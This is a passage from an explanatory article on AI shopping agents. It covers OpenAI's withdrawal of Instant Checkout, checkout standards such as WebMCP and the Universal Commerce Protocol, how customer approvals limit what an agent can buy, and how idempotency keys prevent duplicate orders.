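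Mastercard's example design would also help with wrong orders. Before taking payment, the shop compares the cart with a registered record of what the customer wants, including the item, quantity and total. For the running shoes, this could catch the wrong size if the record included the size the customer wanted.

### Why OpenAI moved away from Instant Checkout

OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) announced Instant Checkout on September 29, 2025. US customers could buy one item at a time from Etsy sellers, and OpenAI said more than a million Shopify merchants would follow. OpenAI removed the feature in March 2026, when only about 30 merchants were using it, according to the software vendor Respan (2026).

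According to Digital Commerce 360, OpenAI said the first version "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide", so it decided to let merchants use their own checkouts while it focused on helping people find products. Walmart, for example, moved to an app inside ChatGPT that lets customers link their accounts, use the loyalty program and pay through Walmart.

Other accounts suggest that customers and merchants had little reason to keep using Instant Checkout. Crazy Egg's *We Tested 120+ AI Shopping Prompts* reports that Walmart offered 200,000 products through it and found that the share of shoppers who bought was three times lower there than on its own website. AI Founders also writes that people chose products in ChatGPT but paid elsewhere. Respan, a weaker source, blames inaccurate prices and stock information, which fits Klyagin's concern about mismatched data.

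None of this shows that the protocol often failed to process orders. A customer who decides to pay on Walmart's website lowers the conversion rate without any technical failure. The larger problem may have been that too few shops supported the protocol. If a direct interface completed 97% of purchases but worked at only 2% of the shops customers wanted, it would serve about 2% of their requests. A browser agent that failed 15% of the time would be far more useful.

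Merchants also had reasons to wait before building a connection. An Adyen survey of more than 200 large merchants, cited by AI Founders, found obstacles including competing protocols, disorganized product data, old systems and unclear liability. After the feature closed, Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* advised companies to minimize investment in such channels until the channels prove their value.

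### Combining a browser with a direct connection

Several companies are trying to make checkout more predictable for agents while still letting them shop at many sites through a browser. WebMCP, a proposed web standard, lets a website offer an agent defined actions, such as adding an item to the cart, so the agent doesn't have to work out what each button does. In September 2026, Shopify extended its WebMCP tools to checkout, where a browser agent can now place an order after the buyer confirms it (Southern, 2026, *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*).

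PayPal's *WebMCP is here* (2026) reports that the browser in ChatGPT's desktop app supports the WebMCP standard. Dots, which use a browser in OpenAI's cloud, may not be able to use it. WebMCP also helps only after the agent has opened the page, so a bot filter can still block the visit before then.

Dots can already avoid some web pages by using plugins, which give them defined actions such as managing a cart, as AI Founders reported. OpenAI's *Product checkout conversion spec* describes checkout plugins that ChatGPT can use directly, but these are in beta with approved partners, so purchases from most shops still have to go through the browser.

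A shared standard could save merchants from building a separate connection for each AI company. Google developed the Universal Commerce Protocol with more than 20 partners, including Shopify, Walmart and Stripe, and released it in January 2026. It covers checkout, accounts, payment tokens and later changes to an order, and it is live for eligible US merchants on Google's AI services, according to Mastercard. Another standard, begun by Meta, Walmart, Stripe and others, would be most useful if it worked with competing companies' agents and carried proof of the customer's approval. If it worked only with its founders' products, merchants would have one more protocol to support.

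### Recovering without buying twice

When a check stops a dot, the simplest remedy is to let the customer finish the purchase. The dot can send a link to the product, along with the chosen size or model and the last total shown. The customer's own browser is less likely to trigger the bot filter, and the customer can log in or answer a question from the bank. The cart may not transfer, though, because it can be tied to the dot's browser session.

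This also works at a shop that refuses orders from agents but accepts them from the customer. After a decline for suspected fraud, the customer should be careful about trying several cards in a row, because thieves do the same when testing stolen cards.

The dot needs a new approval to try a different shop. Park explains that under Wallet's terms, an approval covers only the merchant, items, amount, card and delivery details on the screen, and the customer must approve again if anything important changes before payment. This slows recovery, but it stops a dot from replacing a blocked $60 grinder with a $90 one from another shop without asking.

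The most dangerous failure leaves nobody sure whether the order went through. For example, the dot presses "Pay" and the shop charges the card, but the connection drops before the confirmation page loads. If the dot presses "Pay" again, or the customer buys the grinder themselves, two grinders may arrive.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol uses an idempotency key to avoid duplicate orders. ChatGPT attaches the key to its request to complete an order. If it gets no answer, it resends the request with the same key, and the shop returns the original result instead of creating another order. If the second request has the same key but different details, such as two grinders instead of one, the shop rejects it as a conflict. OpenAI requires merchants to demonstrate both responses before going live.

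The protection fails if the agent uses a new key for the second attempt or if the shop ignores the key. The shop should also record the key before it charges the card. Otherwise, a second request that arrives while the first is still in progress could cause a second charge.

An ordinary checkout page doesn't give the dot a reliable key for preventing duplicate orders. Some shops detect repeated orders, but the dot can't assume that a given shop will. Before trying again, it should look for a confirmation email, check the customer's order history if it has access, and ask the customer to look for a pending charge. A pending charge alone doesn't prove that the shop accepted the order. If the evidence is unclear, the dot should wait or ask the shop, because waiting for a late order is usually less trouble than returning a duplicate.
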